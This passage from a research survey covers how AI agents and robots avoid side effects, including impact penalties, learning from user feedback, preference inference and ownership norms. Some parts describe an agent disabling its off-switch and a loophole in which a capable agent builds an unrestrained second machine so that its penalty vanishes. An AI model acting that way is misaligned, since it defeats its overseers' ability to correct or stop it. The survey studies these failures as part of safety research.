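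|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, one-step comparison | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The penalty for disabling the off-switch depends on how far ahead the comparison looks. The one-step version compares disabling the switch now with waiting a moment and then pursuing the auxiliary goals. The best way to pursue them after waiting is to disable the switch on the next step, so the two options look nearly the same and the penalty is small. The full version compares what happens if the agent does nothing for several steps after either choice. At the end, the agent is still running if it disabled the switch but off if it waited, so the penalty is large. However,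 the agent needed a perfect model of the room to look ahead in this way.

These results support penalizing gains as well as losses. They are weaker evidence that measuring ability is better than measuring reachability. Relative reachability failed the vase room because of the baseline the researchers gave it, and they expected it to pass all five rooms with their own baseline and the absolute value.

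The more surprising result was that nonsense goals worked at all, and that as few as five were enough in the crate room. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, a person who goes hiking takes longer to reach the airport, though hiking and flying have little in common. If abilities weren't linked, the researchers would have expected to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled avoiding side effects.

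They also found that the agent never finishes the task if $\lambda$ is above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and after that the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty is therefore exactly $\lambda$, and finishing the task is worth $1 - \lambda$. This is 0.33 at the default setting of 0.67, and negative when $\lambda$ is above 1.

The researchers decided what counted as a side effect. They adapted four of the rooms from earlier tests and designed the off-switch room themselves. Their hidden score deducts the same 2 points for hitting a human as for wedging a crate, so it doesn't measure severity. The agent avoided the human because a collision would reduce its control over what happens next, not because it would hurt. In *Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), a post about the experiments, Turner explains that the agent loses some of this control because the human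 disappears when the agent bumps into them.

Random goals also don't distinguish the leaf from the mug. If a goal assigns every state an arbitrary number, states with a whole leaf are worth as much on average as states with a whole mug. The expected penalty for permanently destroying either one is therefore the same, provided the two play the same part in everything else the robot can do.

### A larger test in SafeLife

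Each gridworld had at most dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes a much harder test released by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organization. The test is a video game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead and changes according to how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread far. According to the paper, both relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before they could cope with a large, changing world like this one.

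Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied this view in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agent earned reward for building patterns of gray cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The levels also contained green patterns, which had no effect on its reward. The side-effect score measured the distance between the green cells at the end of an episode and where they would have been if the agent had never acted. Disturbing one green pattern typically added 4 points to the score. The benchmark's designers had therefore decided in advance that side effects meant changes to green cells, but the agent was not given this information.

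Drawing a random reward for each of billions of states was impractical, so the researchers generated one auxiliary goal from what the agent saw in the game. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used its observations to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data, to reduce each view of the game to a single number. That number served as the auxiliary reward, and a second network learned Q-values for it over the next million steps. The agent then trained on its real task with the penalty, for 3.9 million steps in most cases. The table compares it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

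| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build gray patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its initial state, caused fewer side effects than attainable utility did when the agent removed red cells or built among many green ones. In those levels little changed unless the agent changed it, so the crude penalty almost matched the side-effect score. But the agent earned less reward with this method, partly because it was penalized for moving crates that it could put back. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. Attainable utility has a clearer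 advantage in a world that changes by itself, which is also more realistic.

The reason the method worked is less clear. The researchers suspected that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so the loss would show up in almost any single goal. However, when they replaced the autoencoder with a random formula for turning views into rewards, side effects fell by 48% in the levels with randomly appearing cells and only slightly in the others, so the choice of goal evidently mattered. The researchers were surprised by the disappointing results from using four or eight auxiliary goals, which should have helped if the gridworld results carried over. They also wondered whether the penalty had helped the agent learn its main task for some unrelated reason.

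The penalty reduced side effects less in a separate comparison of settings on the building task with few green cells than in the main test. There, the standard version earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward and caused just over half the side effects. Raising $\lambda$ far enough made the agent stop moving. The main test scored agents on the levels they had trained on, but the penalty still reduced side effects when every episode took place in a new level.

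Green cells are a convenient stand-in for things people care about because a program can count them. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), a follow-up project that also used SafeLife, describes how hard it is to define a side-effect score that works across many settings. Neither of Turner's experiments measured how people would feel about a crate in a corner or a ruined pattern.

### The agent's abilities and everyone else's

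Turner's theory is about what people can achieve, but his formula measures what the agent can achieve. He expected the agent's abilities to serve as a substitute for two main reasons. First, if abilities rise and fall together across goals, an agent that can still pursue many random goals can probably also still do what its designers actually want, and they can then redirect it. Second, an agent can often gain power by taking resources from others or by resisting correction, so penalizing its gains should protect people indirectly. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner argues that the absolute value often discourages an agent from making life harder for others, even when nothing in the formula represents them.

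The substitution works best when the agent and the person need the same things. If a robot breaks the only mug, it can't serve tea and the user can't drink any. The substitution works less well for the robot that locks the kitchen and keeps the key. The penalty discourages the robot from taking the key, but if it already had the key, the penalty for locking the door is close to zero. A robot that uploads the user's letter may also be just as able to pursue its auxiliary goals as before.

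The designer can narrow the gap by choosing the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues suggest training a factory robot to handle vases, clean floors and make widgets, and then using those jobs as its auxiliary goals when it takes on a more ambitious task. The penalty would then cover vases, messes and equipment without a separate rule for each, but the designer has to know that those jobs matter.

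Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, told Turner about a loophole that a very capable agent might exploit, though he wasn't the first to point it out. The agent could build a second machine that pursues the task without restraint and also holds the first agent back, so that the first agent's measured abilities stay the same whatever it does. The penalty would then vanish, however much damage the second machine did. Turner largely agreed with the criticism and had no fix for it.

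Some researchers doubted the whole line of work, and Turner collected their objections in a question he posted online, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who had supported a grant to Turner but thought the research very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core problems of AI alignment. Habryka noted that several researchers shared his doubts, but that others whose judgment he trusted were excited about the research.

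Turner became more cautious about the method. In 2020 he was fairly optimistic that it would basically solve side effects for AI systems less capable than humans. In June 2021 he added a note to *Attainable Utility Preservation* saying he now expected it to solve only a significant part of the problem, and only when one agent acts for one person. He expected problems when the agent has no body. A robot that damages something nearby usually changes what it can do next, but an effect on the other side of the world may not change what the agent can do. This is a serious limitation for an agent that sends emails, because most of its side effects fall on people elsewhere.

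Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still presented the method as a way to make agents conservative and keep options open. In October 2024, he remembered the work fondly but found his proposed uses for it quaint. He had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and from agents learning by trial and error, but it came from systems that learned from language.

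*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts the penalty by replacing Q-values with scores of any kind. It also adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent operates, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur over the long run. This adjustment requires someone to identify those outcomes, a task Turner and his colleagues had hoped to spare the designer.

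## The view that only the people affected can say which side effects matter

Krakovna tried to measure side effects without considering what people value, and concluded that a useful measure has to take those values into account. Other researchers start from that conclusion. In their view, an agent has to learn which side effects matter from the people who live with the results, because a stain that upsets one person may not bother another.

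Designers are poorly placed to guess which side effects will matter to the people affected. Saisubramanian and colleagues list cultural differences between designers and users as one reason side effects are discovered late. They mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked onto it, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia.

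### A penalty that depends on the user

In their 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues write the penalty for a side effect as

$$R_{N,\theta}(\zeta, E)$$

where $\zeta$ is the agent's trajectory, $E$ is the environment and $\theta$ is the user's tolerance. Suppose the straight path is certain to dirty the rug. Two users can agree about that and still have different values of $\theta$, so that the penalty is 2 for one and 10 for the other. The robot can't work out which applies by studying the rug.

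The penalty and the task may also come in different units, such as the cost of cleaning and the time spent pushing a box. Subtracting a weighted penalty from the reward requires an exchange rate between the two. Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the objectives instead. The robot first works out the lowest cost at which it could do its task. It may then exceed that cost by a limited amount, called the slack, to reduce side effects:

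$$\min_\pi\ \text{penalty}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le C^* + \delta$$

Here $C(\pi)$ is the expected cost of the task under policy $\pi$, $C^*$ is the lowest possible cost and $\delta$ is the slack.

Suppose the easiest route for a push goes straight over the rug and takes 10 units of effort, a route across one corner takes 12, and a route all the way round takes 13. With a slack of 25%, the robot may use up to 12.5 units, so it dirties the corner. The rug stays clean only if the slack is at least 30%. How much the user loves the rug makes no difference, because the penalty only ranks the routes that fit within the slack. A robot with a weighted penalty would take the longer route if the penalty were large enough. The robot with slack will also use all of it to spare the rug a trivial mark. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are unwelcome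 but not dangerous, and say that the ranking might have to change for dangerous ones.

Taken literally, the paper's formula is stricter than this example suggests, because it limits the loss at every step. No action may fall short of the best one by more than $(1-\gamma)\delta$, which is 0.125 for a slack of 2.5 and the paper's discount factor of 0.95. This guarantees that the total loss stays within the slack. But a detour that wastes a move or two where it leaves the direct path could exceed the limit for that step, even if its total loss were acceptable.

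A user may not know what slack to choose, so the paper includes a way to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. The algorithm plans the task with every action available, plans it again without the actions that cause side effects, and takes the difference in cost, which is 3 for the rug. If the task can't be done without side effects, the user has to set the slack. In tests of that case, the researchers used 15%, because the calculated values had usually been within 15% when side effects were avoidable. They didn't vary $\theta$, and no real user chose a slack. The formulation accounts for personal tolerance, but the tests didn't measure how much tolerance varies from one person to another.

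### Learning the penalty from feedback

A newly installed robot doesn't know the penalties and needs somebody to teach it. Saisubramanian and colleagues compare four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Puts a number on actions the robot picks at random | People find exact numbers hard to give |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects actions the robot picks at random | It is hard to judge an action in isolation |
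| Corrections | Watches the robot, stops it and names a better action | Somebody has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task a few times | The robot learns nothing about places the person didn't go |

The robot uses this feedback to build a model that predicts the penalty for actions nobody has judged, and then plans again within its slack. The researchers tested the method on 15-by-15 grids, with a program supplying all the feedback in place of people. In one test the robot pushed a box over surfaces that it could damage badly, slightly or not at all, and in the other a car drove through puddles.

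Corrections needed the fewest samples. Exact penalties and approval both reduced side effects considerably after 500 questions, but that is a lot of questions to ask a person. Demonstrations were less reliable, and adding more of them didn't always help.

The researchers also simulated a strict user, who rejected every action with a side effect, and a lenient one, who rejected only actions with severe effects. The lenient user taught the robot nothing about mild effects, so it had no reason to avoid them even where doing so had no downside. The strict user's feedback worked less well when every route did some damage, because the robot couldn't tell mild damage from severe. Simple approval doesn't show whether a user would rather avoid an action or wants it ruled out entirely, and a robot needs to know that when it has to choose between two kinds of damage.

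Feedback can also mislead the robot because of where it was gathered. With corrections and demonstrations, the robot treats any action the person didn't choose as unacceptable. Someone who happens to walk round the left side of a table may teach it that the right side is forbidden. The bias does less harm if the samples come from the routes the robot uses. When the simulated robot learned by exploring, it mostly saw the area around its usual route, which was often sufficient.

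More feedback doesn't help a robot that can't perceive what the person is reacting to. In one test, researchers removed the type of surface from the robot's description of the room, leaving only whether the robot was pushing the box. The robot then received feedback that pushing was fine (on bare floor) and terrible (on the rug), but it couldn't tell the two situations apart.

The paper proposes that the user of such a robot change the room, for example by covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving it off the robot's path. In box-pushing simulations, a program acting as the user needed to see at most five of the robot's runs to find a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route. The paper also cites research in which human subjects were generally willing to make minor changes of this kind. Moving a rug may be easier than answering 500 questions, but the user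 still has to do some of the work.

### Asking which features may change

Zhang, Durfee and Singh point out in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018) that users often lack the time, patience or foresight to list everything a robot should leave alone. Users may also wrongly assume the robot knows that an open door lets the cat out. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise expect this to happen more often as untrained people give instructions in ordinary language, because they will expect the system to fill the gaps with common sense, as a person would.

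Zhang and colleagues make the robot responsible for finding the gaps in its knowledge of what it may change. It sorts the features of the room into free features, such as its own position, which may change; locked features, such as a priceless vase, which may not; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user says they may change. The user only has to answer questions about particular features.

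The algorithm limits the number of questions by first dropping those that couldn't affect its plans. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and other routes involve opening a door or moving one of two boxes. The robot never asks about a third box and another closed door in the room, because its best route wouldn't involve moving that box or opening that door, whatever else the user allowed.

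It then chooses the question it would least regret having asked. For a question $q$, the maximum regret is

$$MR(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\ \big[u(q', c) - u(q, c)\big]$$

where $c$ is the set of features the user would really allow the robot to change, $q'$ is another question it could have asked, and $u$ is the value of the best plan it knows to be safe after the answer.

Suppose a robot's safe route takes 20 steps, a route over the rug takes 10, and a route that requires moving the table takes 12. The robot may ask the user about only the rug or the table. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the user protects the rug but would have let it move the table. The robot then takes 20 steps when it could have taken 12, a regret of 8. If it asks about the table, the worst case is that the user protects the table but would have let it cross the rug, a regret of 10. So it should ask about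 the rug, which has the smaller worst-case regret.

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm in 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets placed at random. It always found the question with the lowest maximum regret, much faster than a search through every possible question. Its advantage over a simpler method was greatest when the robot could ask about four carpets out of ten relevant ones. With very few relevant carpets, or with enough questions to cover nearly all of them, almost any method did well. The tests show that the robot can choose its questions efficiently, but no people took part, so they don't show whether people would understand the questions or stand by their answers once the carpet was dirty.

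The user can also say that a feature may change as long as the robot puts it back. For example, the user might let the robot open a door if it closes it afterward. Since closing a door takes only one extra step, the algorithm did not ask whether the robot could leave the door open, and used the question to ask about the carpet instead.

The robot can get stuck under this cautious method, because every route may touch something the user hasn't mentioned. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the robot asks the user questions until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and tries to ask as few as possible on average. Both papers treat the user's answers as final, even though the user may have no right to let the robot move a neighbour's mug.

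### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

A robot can learn some of people's preferences without asking, because people have already arranged their rooms to suit themselves. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot should do the same.

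Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They imagine a resident called Alice who has been acting in the room for some time before the robot arrives. Alice supplies no instructions about side effects, only the room as she left it. Let $w$ stand for the weights she might put on features such as unbroken vases. For each $w$, the algorithm considers all the things she might have done and adds up the probabilities of those that end in the room the robot sees, $s_0$:

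$$p(s_0 \mid w) = \sum_{\tau\ \text{ending in}\ s_0} p(\tau \mid w)$$

It then picks the $w$ that makes this probability highest and adds the inferred preferences to the reward for the robot's task. The calculation assumes that Alice usually does what suits her best, and that the worse a mistake is for her, the less often she makes it.

Suppose Alice would have a 2% chance of breaking a vase each day if she didn't care about it. After 100 days, the vase would still be whole with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 0.13. If she did care, she would be careful, and the vase would almost certainly be whole. An intact vase is therefore about 7.5 times as likely if she cares about it. But if the vase stood in a corner she never visited, it would survive either way, and the robot would learn nothing about whether she cares.

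Shah and colleagues compared this method with relative reachability and with a penalty for any change to the room's features. The table shows which robots behaved as the researchers wanted.

| Test | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train moving on a track | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to collect, no instructions | No | No | Yes |
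| Train needs a battery, reward mentions the train | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, reward omits the train | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second test, the robot with the penalty for any change broke the train to keep it in the same place. The battery tests show the main advantage of inferring preferences. The train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery, and a used battery can't be replaced. Both penalties count using a battery as a side effect to avoid. Given a room with a running train and a missing battery, the inference algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because the room looks the same whether a battery was used up or thrown away.

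In the last test, the robot smashed the vase. Alice had never had a reason to go near it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it. The robot did spare the vase when the algorithm didn't know where Alice had started and considered every possibility, because some of her possible paths led past it. This failure is likely to matter in a real home, where a robot may go behind furniture or into cupboards that people rarely disturb.

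Shah and colleagues used small gridworld rooms that no real resident had arranged. They gave the algorithm a complete model of how each room worked and chose the relevant features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces much of this with learned models that reconstruct the past by working backwards from the present. According to the paper, though, the state of a room can't completely replace other information about the reward.

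A room also contains things that nobody chose. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air but didn't put it there, so the algorithm in their paper wouldn't infer this preference. An old stain may remain because the owner doesn't mind it or because she has never had time to clean it. If the neighbour's mug sits safely beside the user's, the mugs' positions don't show which owner would be more upset if theirs broke.

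### Giving weight to other people's goals

A user can also teach the robot to ignore harm to somebody else. The severe side effect in the driving test was splashing a pedestrian. The program that supplied the feedback counted this as severe, but in a real car the feedback would probably come from a passenger, who would not be splashed.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed adding other people's prospects to the agent's reward. When the agent finishes its task and leaves the world in state $s'$, it receives

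$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i V_i(s')$$

where $r_1$ is its ordinary reward for the last step and $V_i(s')$ is the future reward that person $i$ can expect from that state, averaged over the goals the person might have. The numbers $\alpha_i$ are "caring coefficients", which set how much each person counts. Because $V_i$ depends on what that person can do, a robot that locks the kitchen and keeps the key now loses reward if the user can't make lunch. Relative reachability and attainable utility largely miss this harm.

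In one experiment, two agents each needed the only key to a factory where they could build a box. They acted at the same time, and the first received a share of the second's reward. The table shows how the outcome depended on the size of that share.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
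| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's points any weight above 1/90. Even a weight that small prevents nearly all the harm. At weights above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, and their combined total stays at −58.

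Too much consideration for one person can hurt another. In a different example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that one of them owns. The owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. If the acting agent gives the owner no weight, it crosses the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around, and with a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too. The third agent would call the fence a side effect, even though the owner would probably call it a kindness.

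The designer also has to decide how to combine different people's interests. Alamdari and colleagues describe an agent that leaves a doll for several others to play with. If it maximizes their average prospects, it puts the doll near most of them. If it considers only the worst case, it moves the doll closer to whoever is farthest away. If it gets no credit for making anyone better off, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would inconvenience one of them. Each rule is a reasonable reading of "be considerate", and the designer can't choose between them by mathematics alone.

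This approach can protect those who cannot give feedback. Klassen and colleagues give an example from their earlier work in which a robot truck, on its way to a factory, leaks oil that blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner that tries to keep the animals' goals within reach can clean up a few patches of oil, even though its instructions mention only the factory. The researchers wrote the animals' possible goals into the program themselves and suggest that future systems could learn such information from data.

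Alamdari and colleagues likewise assumed that the agent already had a list of what others might want and how likely each possibility was. They suggest building this list by watching people or asking a crowd, but tested neither. They also note that people's rewards may be on different scales. If the neighbour's broken mug counts as −20 and the user's wasted minute as −1, somebody has to decide that those numbers are comparable. The caring coefficients could correct for a difference in scale, but the person who sets up the robot chooses them, not the neighbour. That person could give the neighbour a weight of zero, or a negative one, which would reward the robot for breaking her mug.

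## The view that permission counts as well as outcome

The neighbour might object to any caring coefficient, however generous, because the mug belongs to her and nobody asked her permission. On this view, a side effect can be wrong even if little is lost and the robot puts everything right. Suppose the robot borrows her mug to water a plant, washes it and puts it back before she misses it. She may still mind, even though the penalties described so far would be small or zero.

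### What an owner is entitled to

*Ownership Rights*, a review of psychological research by Nancekivell, Millar and colleagues, compares three accounts of what people think owners are entitled to. The philosopher Frank Snare proposed an influential one in 1972 with three rights: owners may use their property, other people may not use it without the owner's consent, and owners may transfer it to someone else. A second account splits use into many separate rights, such as holding, modifying or destroying the property. A third recognizes a single right, to decide what happens to the property.

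The choice of account matters when a robot means well. If it glues the chipped handle of the neighbour's mug without asking, she can still drink from the mug, lend it or sell it. But the robot has made a decision that was hers to make, so on the third account it has wronged her even though the repair helps her. Nancekivell and colleagues suggest that people may think of ownership in roughly this way, partly based on a study in which preschool children listed many things a person could do with an object if that person or nobody owned it, but few if somebody else did. For these children, ownership seemed to restrict other people more than it gave the owner extra permissions. Most of the research comes from Western cultures.

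The reviewers also suggest that the same principle covers people's bodies. Combing a stranger's hair or looking through their diary may do no harm, but both require permission. This would explain why the robot is wrong to read the diary even if it puts it back, which relative reachability can miss. The principle also distinguishes the neighbour's mug from the leaf without measuring how much people value either, because nobody has to give permission for a leaf. It is less helpful for the leaked letter, because owning a sheet of paper doesn't explain why its contents are private, and the robot that photographed the letter never touched it.

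### Consent and compensation

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes between property rules and liability rules as ways of protecting entitlements, which are claims that the state will back against other people. A property rule requires consent, so anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder, who can refuse any price. A liability rule requires only compensation, so someone may take or destroy the entitlement if they pay "an objectively determined value".

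If a compensation rule protects the neighbour's mug, replacing it is enough. She gets only what a mug costs, even if it was a present from her late father and she would have asked for more. Under a consent rule, a replacement is not enough, because she has also lost the chance to say no.

Consent rules work badly when there are too many people to ask. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels, each worth $8,000 to its owner. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to have a park there. The park would be worth $10 million to the residents, $2 million more than the land is worth to its owners. But if enough owners hold out for a share of that difference, the total price rises above $10 million and the park isn't built. If the state sets the price, the deal can go through. Accidents raise a similar problem, since drivers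 can't negotiate in advance with everyone they might injure.

A thief knows what he is going to take and from whom, so he could have made an offer. Calabresi and Melamed argue that the law doesn't simply charge him for what he took because the official price only approximates what the thing is worth to its owner. The thief's willingness to pay that price therefore doesn't show that he values the thing more than the owner does. If paying were enough, anyone could also turn a rule that requires consent into one that requires only compensation. The law therefore adds a penalty, which they call an "undefinable kicker".

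A robot can resemble either the driver or the thief. If it has a one in a thousand chance of knocking something over in any room it enters, it is like the driver, and compensation seems reasonable. But suppose its planner calculates that the short path will probably break the neighbour's mug, and the robot takes that path because mugs are cheap. It had enough information to message her first, so she could reasonably see this as closer to theft, even though nobody wanted the mug broken.

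Calabresi and Melamed add a third kind of protection, which bars the holder of an entitlement from selling it, sometimes because the holder is a child or is drunk. A household robot might need a similar rule for when a child tells it to throw away her own inhaler.

### Prices and prohibitions

Engineers can write both kinds of rule into a robot's planning. In the box-moving example, the direct path was worth 14 points and the detour 10. Suppose the direct path now breaks the neighbour's mug. A compensation rule subtracts a price $c$, which leaves the direct path worth $14 - c$, and the robot breaks the mug whenever $c$ is below 4. A consent rule limits what the robot may do:

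$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\text{task reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_t \notin F(s_t)$$

Here $F(s_t)$ is the set of actions in state $s_t$ that affect somebody's property without the owner's consent. The robot takes the detour however cheap the mug is. If there is no detour, it has to ask the owner or leave the box where it is. A penalty of 5 would also make the robot take the detour, but not if the task were valuable enough.

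Relative reachability, attainable utility and the caring coefficients all penalise side effects without forbidding them. They are incomplete as compensation rules because the robot only loses points and the neighbour receives nothing. The locked features that Zhang and colleagues described are closer to a consent rule, except that the user unlocks them even when someone else owns the thing affected.

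### A robot that learns who owns what

A robot can't follow a consent rule unless it knows what belongs to whom. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns this, and demonstrated it on a robot called Baxter. The system stores three kinds of information:

- general rules that forbid an action under some condition, such as throwing away anything that somebody owns;
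- permissions and prohibitions for particular objects, which allow for exceptions such as a favourite pencil;
- the probability that each person owns each object.

The robot treats any action that it has no reason to forbid as allowed. Its prohibitions are uncertain because they depend on who owns an object, which the robot may not know for sure. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the rule against throwing away owned things applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75. The robot keeps the wallet only if this strength exceeds a threshold set by the user. If the user sets the threshold at 0.8, the robot will throw the wallet away when it tidies the room, even though the wallet probably belongs to Alexis.

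The robot learns mostly from being told not to do things. If it reaches for a mug and somebody says "Don't, that's Casey's!", it can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it mustn't pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. It builds general rules from single prohibitions by starting with a rule that has no conditions, then adding conditions until the rule covers the forbidden case without covering too many allowed ones. If somebody later allows an action that a rule forbids, the robot tries to narrow the rule. People can also give it rules directly, but it checks them against earlier examples, because a person who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it.

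A prohibition can also reveal who owns something, by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{owned} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{owned})\; P(\text{owned})}{P(\text{forbidden})}$$

Suppose the robot assigns a 30% probability to Casey owning a cup and considers no other possible owners. Its only rule forbids throwing away things that someone owns. If somebody stops it from throwing the cup away, the probability that Casey owns the cup rises to 1, because the robot has no other explanation. If the robot also has a rule against throwing away dirty things, and there is an independent 50% chance that the cup is dirty, the probability that at least one rule forbids throwing it away is 0.65. Being stopped then raises the probability that Casey owns the cup only to $0.3/0.65$, or about 0.46.

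The robot may also be missing a rule. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given it conflict with its rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. The robot had to learn not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up one person's blocks and not to collect red ones. The table shows how often the robot's learned rules correctly classified an action as allowed or forbidden.

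| Share of permissions given | Owners known for certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3%, so these figures make the system look somewhat better than it is. On F1, a stricter measure that depends on how well the robot picks out forbidden actions, the system scored only about 0.52 out of 1 with a quarter of the permissions.

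In another test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to. It started with no rules and received a correction after each mistake. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes over the 20 blocks, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. Sometimes it left a block it could have thrown away, and sometimes it threw away a block it wasn't allowed to, which in a home could mean throwing away somebody's wallet.

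The robot also guessed the owners of unclaimed blocks from their position, their colour and who had handled them recently. After learning the owners of half the blocks, it identified the owners of the rest with about 90% accuracy. The simulation made this easier by placing each person's blocks together and having owners handle their own blocks most. Those clues would mislead the robot about the neighbour's mug, which looks just like the user's, stands beside it, and was probably last moved by the user.

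Another weakness is that a false claim of ownership would defeat the protection. In the demonstration on Baxter, a second person told the robot to throw away an object it had identified as the first person's, and it refused. When he claimed the object as his alone, the robot threw it away. An honest mistake might have the same effect, and according to *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, people disagree about who owns things more than they realize. The system also can't represent borrowing, or an owner's wider rights and duties. It could learn to leave the neighbour's mug alone, but not that she had lent it to the user until Friday.

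### The reply from outcomes

Someone who thinks only outcomes matter can still want a robot to follow ownership rules, because ownership may indicate other facts that affect how much harm the robot does.

The owner of a damaged object usually bears the loss. If the robot breaks the user's mug to save the user a minute, the same person gains and loses, but if the mug belongs to a neighbour, she loses it and only the user benefits.

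The owner is the person to ask because she knows best what the mug is worth to her. Messaging her takes little effort compared with the harm of mistakenly smashing a present from her father. Calabresi and Melamed defend consent rules on similar economic grounds, and they favour compensation where asking would cost too much. Someone who cares only about outcomes would expect this pattern, whereas someone who thinks permission matters in itself has to explain why compensation can replace it when asking is too expensive.

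Ownership also indicates whose plans are likely to be upset. The neighbour expects to find her mug where she left it. If robots could borrow anything they were able to return, people would have to check their cupboards before inviting guests, or lock them. So even an otherwise harmless borrowing can do some damage by making everyone's property less secure. This resembles Calabresi and Melamed's reason for punishing a thief who pays in full.

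Some psychologists also doubt that people start from a notion of rights. Boyer (2023), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, objects that crediting people with a theory of ownership means assuming ideas about possession and ownership that themselves need explaining. His own model draws on how people compete for resources and expect others to cooperate. If he is right, the feeling that a mug is mine grew out of dealing with rivals and partners. We still couldn't infer from that whether people today object to harmless borrowing, because the feeling can outlast the reason it arose.

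A compromise is to ask what the owner would have agreed to. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) argue that people sometimes decide whether they may break a rule by imagining how the parties would bargain. In a case of this kind from *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property without permission, and Hank could share the money with the neighbour. The neighbour would presumably say yes if the offer were a million dollars to paint his mailbox blue, but not if it were a hundred dollars to demolish his house.

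Machines could attempt the same reasoning. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to imagine such a bargain when conditions are unusual and the stakes are at least moderate. For a borrowed mug, a model following that prompt would probably apply a simple rule about other people's things instead. But a robot that imagines the neighbour's consent is still predicting her answer, and she may want it to ask even when it would have guessed correctly.

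### Where the predictions differ

In most ordinary cases the two accounts agree, because taking somebody's property without asking usually leaves them worse off. The table lists cases in which the accounts disagree. The outcome column covers only what happens in the case itself.

| What the robot does | If only the outcome counts | If permission counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows the neighbour's mug and returns it unharmed | No objection | She can object |
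| Breaks it and supplies an identical one at once | Little objection | Some objection remains |
| Mends the handle without asking | Approval | Approval of the repair, objection to the decision |
| Breaks it after she has agreed to the risk | The loss counts in full | Much less objection |
| Borrows a mug that nobody owns and returns it | No objection | No objection |

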